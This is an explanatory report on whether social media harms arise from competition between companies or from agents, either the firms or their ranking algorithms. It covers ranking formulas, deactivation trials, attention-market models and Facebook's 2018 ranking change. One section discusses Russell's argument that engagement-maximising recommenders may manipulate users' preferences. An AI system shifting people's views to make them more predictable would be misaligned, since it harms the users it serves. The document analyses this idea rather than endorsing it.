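# Do social media harms come from coordination failure or from platforms acting as agents?

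## What are the two explanations, and how could they be told apart?

Social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X are online services where people publish posts and view other people's. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports that they have over 5 billion users, who spend an average of more than two hours a day on them. Most platforms are free to use and sell advertising, so their income depends on how much attention users give them. Critics blame them for compulsive use, distress among young people, political hostility and the spread of falsehoods.

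One explanation is that social media harms come from competition that no one can escape by acting alone. A company that made its product gentler would lose users to its rivals, a creator who stopped chasing attention would lose an audience, and a government that regulated by itself would see little change. The other explanation is that an agent with a goal of its own causes the harm. People who hold this view disagree about whether that agent is the software that picks the posts or the company that runs it.

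Loose use of the word "platform" blurs that disagreement. Here, "platform" means the whole service, "company" means the firm that owns it, and "ranking algorithm" (or "recommender system") means the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees.

### How ranking works

Companies keep some details secret, but the general method is public. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, set it out in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Each time a user opens the app, the software builds a feed in roughly these steps:

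1. A fast, rough filter cuts the mass of available posts down to a few hundred candidates.
2. A machine-learned model estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. These measured actions are what the industry calls engagement. The estimate rests mainly on how similar users treated similar posts.
3. The software multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results, which gives every post a single score.
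4. It sorts the posts by score, highest first, with some adjustments (so that one prolific poster does not fill the whole feed, for instance).
5. It records what the user then does, and the company trains the model further on those records.

In 2018 Facebook introduced a score named "meaningful social interactions", in which a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. By 2020 the company had cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The following example applies these weights to the model's predictions for one user and two posts. The probabilities are invented.

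| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Score with reshares at 30 | Score with reshares at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 | 0.20 + 0.003 = 0.203 |
| An angry political claim | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 |

With the first weight, the angry claim goes to the top, and with the second, the photo does. The user and the predictions are the same in both cases. Only the weight has changed, and people at the company set it. The real formula also covered comments and adjusted for how close the user was to the poster. Comments kept a high weight after 2020, and Narayanan suspects that posts written to provoke them did even better than before.

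Other companies use the same method with different targets. YouTube ranks videos by expected watch time. Until 2012 it ranked them by the chance of a click, and creators responded with lurid thumbnails. According to Cooper and Arnao of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, TikTok's two key measures are time spent on the app and whether users keep returning to it.

A company presumably cares about revenue and about keeping its users content, but nobody has a good way to tell how showing one post affects either a year later. Platforms use engagement as a substitute because clicks and seconds of viewing can be recorded immediately and in huge numbers. The substitute is flawed because people do things they would not endorse on reflection. Cooper and Arnao compare the ranking algorithm to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and keeps refilling it, although the guest had meant to eat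 better.

None of this requires the software to predict any one person's behavior well, because predictions that are poor for each individual are still powerful across a population. Narayanan reports that on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%.

### The harms in dispute

The evidence is uneven, and the best of it concerns compulsive use. In 2020 Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that measured their phone use. They paid one group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day, and was still 12 minutes a day lower than the control group's six weeks after the payments stopped, which is a sign of habit. Another group received an optional tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. 89% used it, and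 their use fell by 16%. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which suggests they were not content with their own behaviour.

From these results and an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use, or about 48 minutes a day. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. "Addiction" is used here in the economist's sense of habit combined with failure to carry out one's own plans. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5, lists no social media addiction. Users still benefit from social media despite overusing it. The researchers estimated the loss from overuse at roughly $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the benefit users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

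Distress is harder to establish. The strongest study of a whole community is *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), which uses Facebook's staggered opening to American colleges between 2004 and 2006. It matches the opening dates at 775 colleges with a long-running student health survey, and compares changes in mental health at colleges that had Facebook with changes at those that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival raised the study's index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. This is equivalent to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%. The effects were larger among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus.

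The early version of Facebook in that study had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content, as the blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. Critics rightly cite this as a reason not to apply the result to present-day platforms. It also means that a ranking algorithm did not cause the harm to those students, which matters a great deal for choosing between the two explanations.

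Experiments on present-day users find smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted around the 2020 American election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults, and paid some to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for one. The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. For comparison, the average effect of a psychological intervention is 0.27 standard deviations.

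Those numbers probably understate how much people's feelings would change in a world without social media. Participants moved most of the time they saved on Facebook, and all of the time they saved on Instagram, to other phone apps, so the trial largely compares using one app with using others. Each participant also left while their friends stayed. By contrast, Braghieri and colleagues measured the effect of a service reaching everybody at once, which includes the effect of other people's use.

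The public argument is mostly about teenagers, whom neither study covers as a group. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media had caused an epidemic of mental illness among the young. The developmental psychologist Candice Odgers wrote in her *Nature* review, *The great rewiring* (2024), that this claim "is not supported by science". She argued that most studies find no large or consistent effect, and that causation may run the other way, with troubled teenagers turning to social media. Much of the data cannot settle the direction because, as After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* notes, most studies measure use and depression at the same moment.

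Haidt has since divided his claim in two. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that ordinary use is not reasonably safe for young people, based on seven lines of evidence that range from surveys and company documents to experiments. They also argue that the spread of social media in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in adolescent mental illness. Separating the claims helps because a product can hurt many of its users without explaining a national trend. There is much more evidence for the first claim than for the second. Braghieri and colleagues calculated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, but only under assumptions they describe as relatively strong. Other influences look bigger in the World Happiness Report (2026), which includes Haidt and Rausch's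 chapter. Among girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school is associated with four times the gain in life satisfaction that is associated with moving from heavy to light social media use.

The trials conflict on polarisation. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and found that this reduced political polarisation. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial in 2020, which found little or no effect on political views or on dislike of the other party. In SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge*, Gentzkow suggests that people hear so much about politics in a presidential election year that removing one source hardly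 matters. Neither trial could detect a change that reaches everyone; if social media has made politicians nastier, for example, that also affects people who deactivate their accounts.

Social media fairly clearly spreads falsehood well, but it is uncertain how many minds this changes. Facebook realised in 2019 that its most viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation. But in the 2020 trial, leaving made little or no difference to whether people believed claims of election fraud, and in the 2018 trial, people who left knew less factual news.

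### When the harm is a coordination failure

A coordination failure is an outcome that no party can leave by acting alone, even though all of them would prefer another outcome they could reach together. Whether social media fits this definition depends on what the companies would prefer, as two small tables show.

Suppose there are two companies, A and B. Each can either maximise engagement or restrain itself, which means giving up some engagement for the sake of its users. The numbers are profits, with A's listed first.

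| Case 1 | B restrains | B maximises |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A maximises | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by maximising whether B restrains (4 against 3) or maximises (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both maximise and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both restrained. Such payoffs could arise because users have limited hours. A company that makes its feed more gripping gains only what it takes from its rival, which economists call business stealing, and both spend more on engineering and get more bad press. The harm here is a coordination failure among companies, which would readily sign an enforceable treaty to restrain themselves.

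| Case 2 | B restrains | B maximises |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A maximises | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |

Maximising is again the better choice whatever the rival does. But now each company earns 4 if both maximise and only 3 if both show restraint, perhaps because gripping feeds increase the total time people spend looking at advertisements. There is no coordination failure here, since an agreement to show restraint would leave both companies worse off. Neither table includes the users, who suffer just as much as before.

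The two cases look identical from outside. In both, two companies are maximising engagement, and each can truthfully say that it would lose by stopping alone. That would be true even if both were happy to continue, so it doesn't prove that they are trapped, although it is often taken as proof. The cases differ in whether the companies would be better off if both stopped than if both continued, which is hard to observe because joint restraint has hardly been tried.

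Case 1 is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. The game changes if a company that maximises against a restrained rival earns 2 instead of 4, say because users and advertisers punish the lone offender. Restraint is then the best reply to restraint (earning 3 rather than 2), while maximising is still the best reply to maximising (1 rather than 0). This game has two stable outcomes, one good and one bad, and the companies may be in the bad one only because each expects the other to keep maximising. Many economists use "coordination failure" only for this situation, but in arguments about social media the phrase usually covers the prisoner's dilemma as well.

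The distinction affects whether an agreement between the companies would need enforcement. In a prisoner's dilemma it would, because each side gains by breaking its promise. Where there are two stable outcomes, a believable joint announcement could be enough, and the companies would then keep to it out of self-interest.

Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist and co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, did most to popularise the competitive explanation. In a 2017 TED talk he described a race for attention, a "race to the bottom of the brain stem", in which every company must appeal to cruder instincts because its rivals will. This description leaves open which table applies, since the companies may wish the race would end or may be happy with the profits it brings them.

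### Who the agent would be

An agent here means a system that acts as it does because of how its actions affect some goal, and that would act differently if those effects were different. A feed that lists the newest post first is not an agent, because it would keep the same order even if every user hated the result.

The company is easier to recognise as an agent. According to Narayanan, in early 2021 Facebook trained a model to spot posts that users would rate as "bad for the world" and pushed those posts down. The model worked, but people opened the app less often, and the company replaced it with a weaker version. This fits the definition of an agent, because the company acted, saw an unwelcome effect on one of its goals, and changed what it did. In March 2026, an American court took a similar view of companies in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, finding Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing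 addictive platforms.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has contributed most to the case that the ranking algorithm is the agent. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argued that an algorithm built to maximise clicks can succeed either by finding what a user already likes or by changing the user so that their clicks are easier to predict, for instance by moving them towards more extreme views. Researchers call such a change an induced preference shift, and it can happen without any engineer intending it.

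Whether real ranking algorithms do this depends on how companies train them. The scoring recipe above predicts a user's reaction to each post and sorts the posts accordingly. It contains no term for how a post will affect the user's tastes next month. Such an algorithm might still change people, but it would be an agent by the definition only if it chose posts because they change people. Formal tests exist for telling these two cases apart.

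Writers on this side often call ranking algorithms "misaligned", meaning that what the system optimises differs from what some party wants. The term is clear only when that party is named. An algorithm that keeps a tired person scrolling at two in the morning is misaligned with that person but may be doing exactly what the company intended. If so, the company is the agent, and the algorithm is its tool. The algorithm might itself be an agent only if it also works against the company's interests, or finds methods that the company neither chose nor knew about.

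In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vendrov and Nixon argued at length that recommender systems are misaligned with their users, though in a 2021 update they conceded that the evidence tying concrete harms directly to these systems was weak and speculative. They said nobody had yet built systems that serve users better because the research was hard and because its results were a public good, something that benefits every company and that each therefore underfunds. The second reason is a coordination failure, so a single argument can use both explanations, with misalignment describing what the software does and coordination failure explaining why nobody fixes it.

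### Four tests

If rivalry between the companies drives the harm, a monopolist should do less of it. Suppose one owner, who cares only about total profit, controlled both companies in the tables. In Case 1, total profit is 6 if both companies show restraint, 4 if only one does, and 2 if both maximise, so the owner would choose restraint. In Case 2, total profit is 8 if both maximise and 6 otherwise, so the owner would have both keep maximising.

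Cooper and Arnao expect the opposite. They think the problem is weak competition. Users stay where their friends are and new services struggle to enter the market, so companies can neglect users and please advertisers. They acknowledge that TikTok is a difficult case for this view, because it entered the market and grew enormously, and its rivals copied its feed. They reply that the new designs still maximised predicted engagement, which helps advertisers more than users. That may be so, but the one big new entrant of recent years did not bring a gentler product. Their case therefore depends on competition among services that do not all rely on advertising, which the industry has not yet seen.

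*Can one company afford restraint?* In both tables, a company that restrains itself alone loses money, going from 1 to 0 in the first and from 4 to 1 in the second, so proof that restraint is costly does not show that the companies regret their situation. Proof that restraint costs little would show much more, because it would mean the company was not forced to continue. The answer may also depend on how long one waits. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short run but lowered it over a year, so some restraint that looks costly in a two-week experiment may turn out to cost nothing.

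One test is to remove the ranking algorithm, show posts in chronological order, and see whether the harm remains. The algorithm cannot be the cause of any harm that does. Early evidence of this kind comes from students who became more depressed on a version of Facebook that had no feed. A parallel test is to replace the company. If a new owner under the same commercial pressures ends up with the same design, the first owner's character explains little. Similar behaviour across companies is weaker evidence than it looks. Narayanan finds that their ranking algorithms are far more alike than different, which could mean either that competition forces one design on all of them or that they all want the same thing and have found the same way to get it.

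*Which remedy works?* The explanations imply different remedies. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma need a common rule with penalties, companies stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes need a credible joint commitment, a harmful algorithm needs a new objective, and a company that profits from harm needs to pay for it through fines or damages. Some relief may come without any of these, as the people who set their own time limits showed. A law that bans some gripping feature for everyone would reduce the harm in both Case 1 and Case 2, so its success wouldn't show which explanation is right. How the companies respond to the law is better evidence. In Case 1 they should want it and press for strict enforcement against their rivals, and in Case 2 they should fight it. Lobbying records and internal documents are a better guide to their position than public statements, since a company can safely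 call for regulation that it expects never to pass.

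## Does competition for attention make platforms worse?

Most economists would expect a monopolist to treat its users worse than competing companies would, because the users have nowhere else to go. Several economists have now built mathematical models of companies that compete for attention instead of money. In these models, a monopolist can treat users better or worse than competing companies do, depending mainly on how much spare time users have and how well they understand what a platform does to them.

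### A model of addictive design

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022), a Bank of Canada working paper later published in *Management Science*, addresses this question most directly. It models one consumer and one or more companies, each with its own platform. Each company first chooses how addictive to make its platform, represented by a number d that is zero or higher. The consumer sees these numbers, decides which platforms to join, and divides her attention among them. She can join as many as she likes, but her total attention cannot exceed a cap, such as the free hours in her day, and every unit she gives a platform takes her away from something else she could be doing. Platforms are free to use, and a company earns more when it gets more attention.

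A platform's addictiveness, d, lowers the benefit the consumer gets from any given amount of use but raises the benefit of spending one more minute there. She would therefore rather join a less addictive platform, yet once she has joined several, she gives more time to the more addictive ones. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that habit could explain this. The more she has used a platform in the past, the more she must use it today to get the same enjoyment, and d measures the strength of this effect. She plans ahead when deciding whether to join but acts on impulse when deciding how long to stay. She foresees this when she decides whether to join, but can protect herself only by staying off the platform.

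A rival affects how addictive a company makes its platform (d) in two ways. The consumer can quit one platform more easily because she can spend the time on the other, so each company has to leave her enough benefit to stay, which pushes d down. But the more addictive platform also takes a larger share of her attention from its rival, and this business stealing pushes d up.

When attention is scarce, business stealing is the stronger effect, and competition makes platforms more addictive. If a consumer already spends all her available time on a harmless platform, a monopolist gains nothing by making it addictive, but two rivals can each use addictiveness to take her time from the other. If she has time to spare, even a monopolist will make its platform more addictive to get more of her time, stopping just before she would quit. A rival then benefits her somewhat, because she can switch to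 it.

### The model with numbers

In their illustration, Ichihashi and Kim use a benefit of 1 − e^−(a − d) from giving a units of attention to a platform, and a cost of 0.5 per unit. An extra unit adds e^−(a − d) of benefit, so the consumer stops when this falls to 0.5, at a = d + 0.69. She would therefore spend 0.69 units on a single harmless platform (d = 0). Her attention is scarce if it is capped at 0.6, but she has time to spare if the cap is 1.2.

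With a cap of 0.6 and a monopolist, the user spends all 0.6 units even at d = 0, so the monopolist leaves d at 0. The user's surplus (benefit minus cost) is 1 − e^−0.6 − 0.3 = 0.151.

Now add a second platform and suppose both start at d = 0, with 0.3 units of attention each. If one company moves to d = 0.05, the consumer shifts her time until another minute is worth the same on both platforms, which gives the more addictive one 0.325 and the other 0.275. She could punish the offender by leaving, but keeping both platforms is worth 0.181 to her and keeping only the harmless one is worth 0.151, so she stays. The rival has the same temptation. Both keep raising d until she would do equally well by dropping one of them:

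2(1 − e^(d − 0.3)) − 0.3 = (1 − e^(d − 0.6)) − 0.3

The solution is d = 0.070, which leaves her with a surplus of 0.112. Each company gets 0.3 units of attention, the same as before they started.

With a cap of 1.2, the monopolist raises d to 0.307, and the consumer spends a full unit of attention and gets zero surplus. Two rivals raise d only to 0.207 and leave her a surplus of 0.050. With these formulas, she is better off with two rivals than with a monopolist once the cap exceeds about 0.81.

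"Less competition" can also mean that one company owns both platforms, as Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Ichihashi and Kim analyse that case separately, and it changes the picture:

| Market | Cap 0.6: addictiveness | Cap 0.6: surplus | Cap 1.2: addictiveness | Cap 1.2: surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One platform | 0 | 0.151 | 0.307 | 0 |
| Two platforms, rival owners | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.207 | 0.050 |
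| Two platforms, one owner | 0 | 0.218 | 0 | 0.302 |

In this example, the consumer always gains from having a second platform but loses from the rivalry between the two. A joint owner has no reason to make them addictive even at the higher cap, because two harmless platforms absorb all 1.2 units. These results don't hold for every cap and cost function. Ichihashi and Kim prove that rivalry is worse for the consumer than joint ownership when attention is scarce enough, and at least as good when attention is plentiful enough. Under a further technical condition, they prove that rivalry is also worse when there are enough platforms.

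The monopolist's good behaviour depends on how it chooses between equally profitable options. When attention is scarce, it earns the same at d = 0 as at somewhat higher values, and the model assumes that it picks the value the consumer likes best. If it picked the one she likes least, competition would always help her. The paper resolves this by supposing that addictive features cost money to build, which seems realistic and gives the monopolist its own reason to leave them out.

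That cost also affects whether the companies are trapped. Ichihashi and Kim show that when it is high enough, competition makes platforms more addictive whatever the cap, and every company would earn more under a common limit on d. This is the prisoner's dilemma of Case 1 in the earlier payoff tables. When the cost is low and users have time to spare, companies acting together would make their platforms more addictive than they do as rivals, and an agreement between them would make users worse off.

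### Usage limits and subscriptions

Ichihashi and Kim then ask what a legal limit on use would do. Senator Josh Hawley's SMART Act proposed a similar limit for social media in the United States in 2019. In the model, such a limit lowers the cap, and its benefit comes entirely from how companies respond.

With a monopolist, limiting the consumer's time to 0.69, the amount she would choose on a harmless platform, removes any reason to raise addictiveness, d, and increases her surplus from zero to 0.153. With two rivals, a limit on total time is only partly effective. Cutting it from 1.2 to 0.6 lowers d from 0.207 to 0.070 and more than doubles her surplus, but no limit on total time brings d to zero, because the companies still compete for the remaining time. A separate limit for each platform would bring d to zero, since attention taken from one could no longer go to the other.

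A person cannot get this benefit by limiting only their own use. With millions of consumers, one person's limit has no effect on how a company designs its platform, so nobody in the model sets one, even though everyone would gain if they all did. Real people do set limits, as the 2020 experiment with a time-limit tool showed, but to control their own habits, a motive the model mostly leaves out.

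Charging a fixed subscription removes the incentive to make a platform addictive, because the company earns nothing from extra minutes. It therefore sets d = 0 and charges for the better service. But users can end up worse off. With the cap at 0.6, two rivals would each charge 0.067, and the consumer's surplus would be 0.084, compared with 0.112 on the free and mildly addictive platforms. Her bargaining power comes from what she could do with the time she saves by quitting a platform. When the platforms are addictive, an extra minute on either is worth more to her, so she can more credibly threaten to quit one and move her time to the other, and each company has to offer her a better deal.

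I would be a mistake to read this as an argument against subscriptions in general.

The result depends on consumers knowing exactly how addictive each platform is and weighing that correctly. Someone who underestimates the harm would gain more from a harmless paid service.

### Why a better algorithm may not win users

Factors other than habit also weaken competition. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two companies whose ranking algorithms learn from their users, so a platform with more users gives better recommendations. Each company commits to a learning algorithm, and then every user picks one platform and stays for the whole period. Users want good recommendations, and companies want as many users as possible.

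When two companies compete for a single user, each has to offer the best algorithm, because otherwise the other can offer it and win the user. With many users, a company can keep them with a worse algorithm. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the best algorithm is worth 5 to someone who is its only user, and 10 to each of a thousand users. An established company has all thousand and runs a mediocre algorithm worth 6 to each. A newcomer launches the best one. Anyone who switches alone gets 5, so nobody switches, although all of them would get 10 if they moved together. This coordination failure among users leaves the established company with no need to improve.

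The company's service can't get much worse, either, because people would leave one by one if its quality fell below 5. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that when each company keeps its data to itself, any quality level from 5 to 10 can be a stable outcome in such an example, but no lower level can be. A company that enters early and collects all the users can settle at the bottom of that range.

If the companies had to share their data, a newcomer would start level, but another problem would appear. An algorithm learns by trying out recommendations that may turn out badly, and the user who receives them takes the risk while everybody benefits from what it learns. Each user would therefore prefer a platform that gives her the safe choices and leaves the experiments to others. A company that experimented as much as is best for users overall would lose them to one that experimented less. In the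 cases modelled, shared data therefore leaves users short of the best outcome. One of those cases allows a direct comparison, in which sharing beats the worst outcome under separate data but falls short of the best.

This is not an argument for monopoly, because without a rival, quality could fall below 5. The model also leaves out addiction, since its companies care about how many users they have, not how many minutes those users spend. It explains how a mediocre feed can survive competition, but most critics of social media have more serious complaints.

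### The case against concentration

Supporters of stronger antitrust enforcement think the problem is too little competition. Cooper and Arnao point out that a company offering a free service cannot charge captive users more, but it can make them more valuable to advertisers by collecting more data and holding their attention longer. They argue that if users had good alternatives, the company would have to design for users instead.

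Cooper and Arnao's best evidence is that better designs already exist. "Bridging" systems recommend posts that people from opposing groups both approve of. Social media companies have used them for community notes, the short corrections that users attach to misleading posts, but not for their main feeds. Another method asks some users about bad experiences and trains a model to predict everyone else's answers. Companies collect such surveys but give far more weight to engagement, partly because it produces much more data. Cooper and Arnao think consumers would value feeds like these more highly, and that some people now avoid social media because every platform offers the same thing. They suggest, among other measures, requiring platforms to work with one another, which would make it easier to leave a service that one's friends use.

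We would expect a company to leave a better design unused if it faced no pressure, but also if it feared losing users' time to a rival. The evidence therefore doesn't distinguish between the two accounts.

Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein argue in *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement* (2022) that if more companies competed, some would try to stand out by being safer. The least addictive platform might publish measures of its quality and advertise to parents, and independent reviewers might rate platforms as they rate washing machines. The safer company would have a reason to publicize the difference, so even people who think they could never become addicted might hear about it.

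They also criticise how American courts measure harm. Courts usually treat higher output as a sign that consumers are better off, since people buy more of what is cheap and good. With an addictive product, higher output may just mean more addiction. In their view, a company that defends a merger by showing that people now use its platform more has not shown whether those people benefit.

Rosenquist and colleagues concede that a company with a healthier product would probably sell fewer advertisements, and that most people would see a subscription as paying for something they can get free elsewhere. They also say that users cannot see a platform's true quality, so companies compete on how good it seems. This is a serious problem for their proposal, because more competition could just as easily produce more gripping feeds unless enough users can tell whether a platform is as good as it seems.

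### How many users notice the harm

In *Addictive Platform Design*, Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026) model competition between a dominant platform and a newcomer. Each platform chooses what share of its feed to fill with harmful content, defined as content that lowers users' well-being but keeps them on the platform longer. "Rational" users take this harm into account when they choose a platform, while "naive" users ignore it. If both platforms have the same share of harmful content, all users prefer the dominant one.

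A monopolist's best choice is either to limit harmful content to the most that rational users will accept and still join, or to give up on rational users and fill the feed with harmful content for naive users. It does the latter if there are few rational users.

The effect of adding a rival depends on how many there are. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the dividing lines fall at roughly 8% and 14% of users:

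- Below 8%, the rival makes no difference to anyone's welfare. The dominant company shows naive users nothing but harmful content, as it would have done anyway. Rational users go to the newcomer, which shows them just enough harmful content to use up whatever they gain by joining.
- Between 8% and 14%, the rival makes things worse. A monopolist would keep harmful content down to about 70% of the feed in order to hold on to rational users. With a newcomer bidding for them, keeping them would take a much cleaner feed, so the dominant company usually gives up on them and goes to 100%.
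- Above 14%, the rival helps. Rational users are now worth fighting for, and the dominant company cuts harmful content to about 46% to keep them. Everyone stays with it, and the newcomer does its good merely by being available.

(The percentages of harmful content follow from solving the model's equations for that example.)

Antitrust policy that helps the newcomer can therefore push the market from the good outcome into a bad one. Once careful users leave, the dominant company has only naive users and no reason to limit harmful content. The newcomer can then treat careful users worse too, because their alternative has become so bad. Banchio and colleagues suggest X and its challengers Threads and Bluesky as a possible illustration, with people who dislike harmful content moving out and X catering to those who remain, but they do not claim to have shown that this happened. In the model, a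 feed can be free of harmful content only if the companies are evenly matched and enough users are rational. For this reason, Banchio and colleagues want competition policy combined with warnings to users and direct limits on harmful content.

The model is theoretical, and the 8% and 14% thresholds come from chosen values, so they shouldn't be expected to appear in real data. According to the paper, the main conclusions hold even when people can use several platforms or care about where their friends are. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, by contrast, competition would drive addictiveness to zero if the consumer could join only one platform. But that consumer can see the harm, unlike naive users.

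### Competing for users and competing for minutes

In a 2019 discussion of recommender systems, a reader of the essay by Vendrov and Nixon suggested that most such systems were monopolies over their own kind of content and so faced no pressure to serve users better. Ivan Vendrov replied that they behaved as if they were in "a life-and-death struggle with each other", because they all really offer a way to pass the time, and that market is extremely competitive. The discussion also raised the possibility that a monopoly might do less harm, since it would not be in a race to the bottom. Vendrov put more of the blame on missing research than on incentives. He believed most companies would adopt a well-tested measure of value to users even if it cost them some revenue in the short term.

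The reader and Vendrov were talking about different markets, and both could be right. Users can find a platform hard to quit because their friends are there, but still easily spend their time elsewhere because a video app is one tap away. That may be the worst combination, because in Ichihashi and Kim's model the threat of quitting restrains companies, while the chance to take users' time from a rival pushes them to make their platforms worse. The model leaves out friends and networks, but it suggests that anything that makes a platform harder to quit weakens this restraint without reducing the incentive to compete for time. Letting users take their contacts with them could therefore help even where adding another advertising-funded app would not.

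The evidence is mixed on whether attention is scarce in the relevant sense. In the deactivation trials, most or all of the saved time went to other apps, which fits a market where companies mainly take users' time from one another. But the self-control problems that Allcott and colleagues measured suggest that design and habit also increase the total time people spend. The demand for the time-limit tool shows that many people know they overuse these apps. That awareness doesn't make them rational in Banchio and colleagues' sense, which would require them to choose a platform on those grounds, and hardly any safer platforms exist.

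The effect of competition may also have changed over time. A young industry can grow by filling hours that people don't yet spend online, and under those conditions competition protects users. Social media now fill so much of people's time that fewer such hours are left, and competition could now be harming users instead.

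## Did rivalry force companies into harmful design?

If rivalry forces companies into harmful designs, a rival's move should usually come before the harmful change, and refusing to follow should hurt a company's business. Leaked documents and court records make it possible to check this for two of the industry's largest recent changes: the ranking formula that Facebook introduced in 2018, and the spread of TikTok's short recommended videos to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube.

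### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the app's main stream of posts, would favour exchanges between friends and family over professionally made content such as video. He said research had found that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He presented the change as a sacrifice because he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

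Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report a second motive from the company's internal documents. Staff feared that users might eventually stop coming, because comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017 and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. The teams that studied the decline never found a definite cause, but they came to suspect that video and other professional content contributed to it. The company drew up its plan quickly, in December 2017, according to a report carried by the broadcaster KEYT.

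Under the new measure, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), a substantial comment or reshare counted as much as 30 likes. A reaction emoji, such as the angry face, or a reshare without added text counted as much as five. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook gave reactions more weight than likes because it took them as a sign that a post had made a stronger emotional impression.

The change helped Facebook's business. In tests from August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly than before and the number of people using the app each day mostly improved.

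Facebook staff soon warned that the new formula was making content on the platform angrier. Publishers and political parties had moved towards outrage because it drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80% because of the formula. Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, which the formula rewarded heavily.

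It is less clear that the average user felt worse. In Facebook's surveys that summer, many people said that the quality of their feeds had dropped. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites two internal comparisons with users who had kept the old ranking. In one, the new ranking increased the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5%. The other surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being after six months. The best-documented damage was to public debate on the platform, which a survey of personal well-being would probably not detect.

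Facebook publicly defended a ranking change by saying it was not the source of the world's divisions. A spokesperson told FOX Business that some of these divisions had been growing for decades (*Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*). That is a fair answer to a claim about society as a whole, but Facebook's staff had made the narrower complaint that the formula was changing what people posted on Facebook.

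### Was a rival behind it?

No rival's move stands out in this history. The company was worried about its own falling numbers and did not know what was causing them. Later evidence suggests that much of the decline in posting had little to do with any competing feed. In its 2025 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) described how people had moved their sharing into private messages and group chats, while their Facebook friend lists filled up with people they no longer knew well. (Meta is the name that the Facebook company took in 2021.)

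Facebook's executives believed that YouTube was taking some of their users' time, but they had no proof when they changed the ranking. They got proof in October 2018, when YouTube went down for 90 minutes and time spent on Facebook rose by 7%. One executive wrote that night that the company had never before had data to support this belief.

The change also sacrificed some of the time people spent on Facebook, which is odd if the company was competing for that time. Facebook wanted to stop people from leaving, a pressure that makes platforms better in Ichihashi and Kim's model. Here, it led the company to adopt a measure that it thought reflected something users valued, but the measure was a bad one. James Barnes, a former employee, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together and had not understood how the change might backfire, which would mean the harm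 began as a mistake.

Facebook's response to the warnings is harder to excuse. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. Colleagues later focused on a part of the ranking called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. In early tests, weakening it for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

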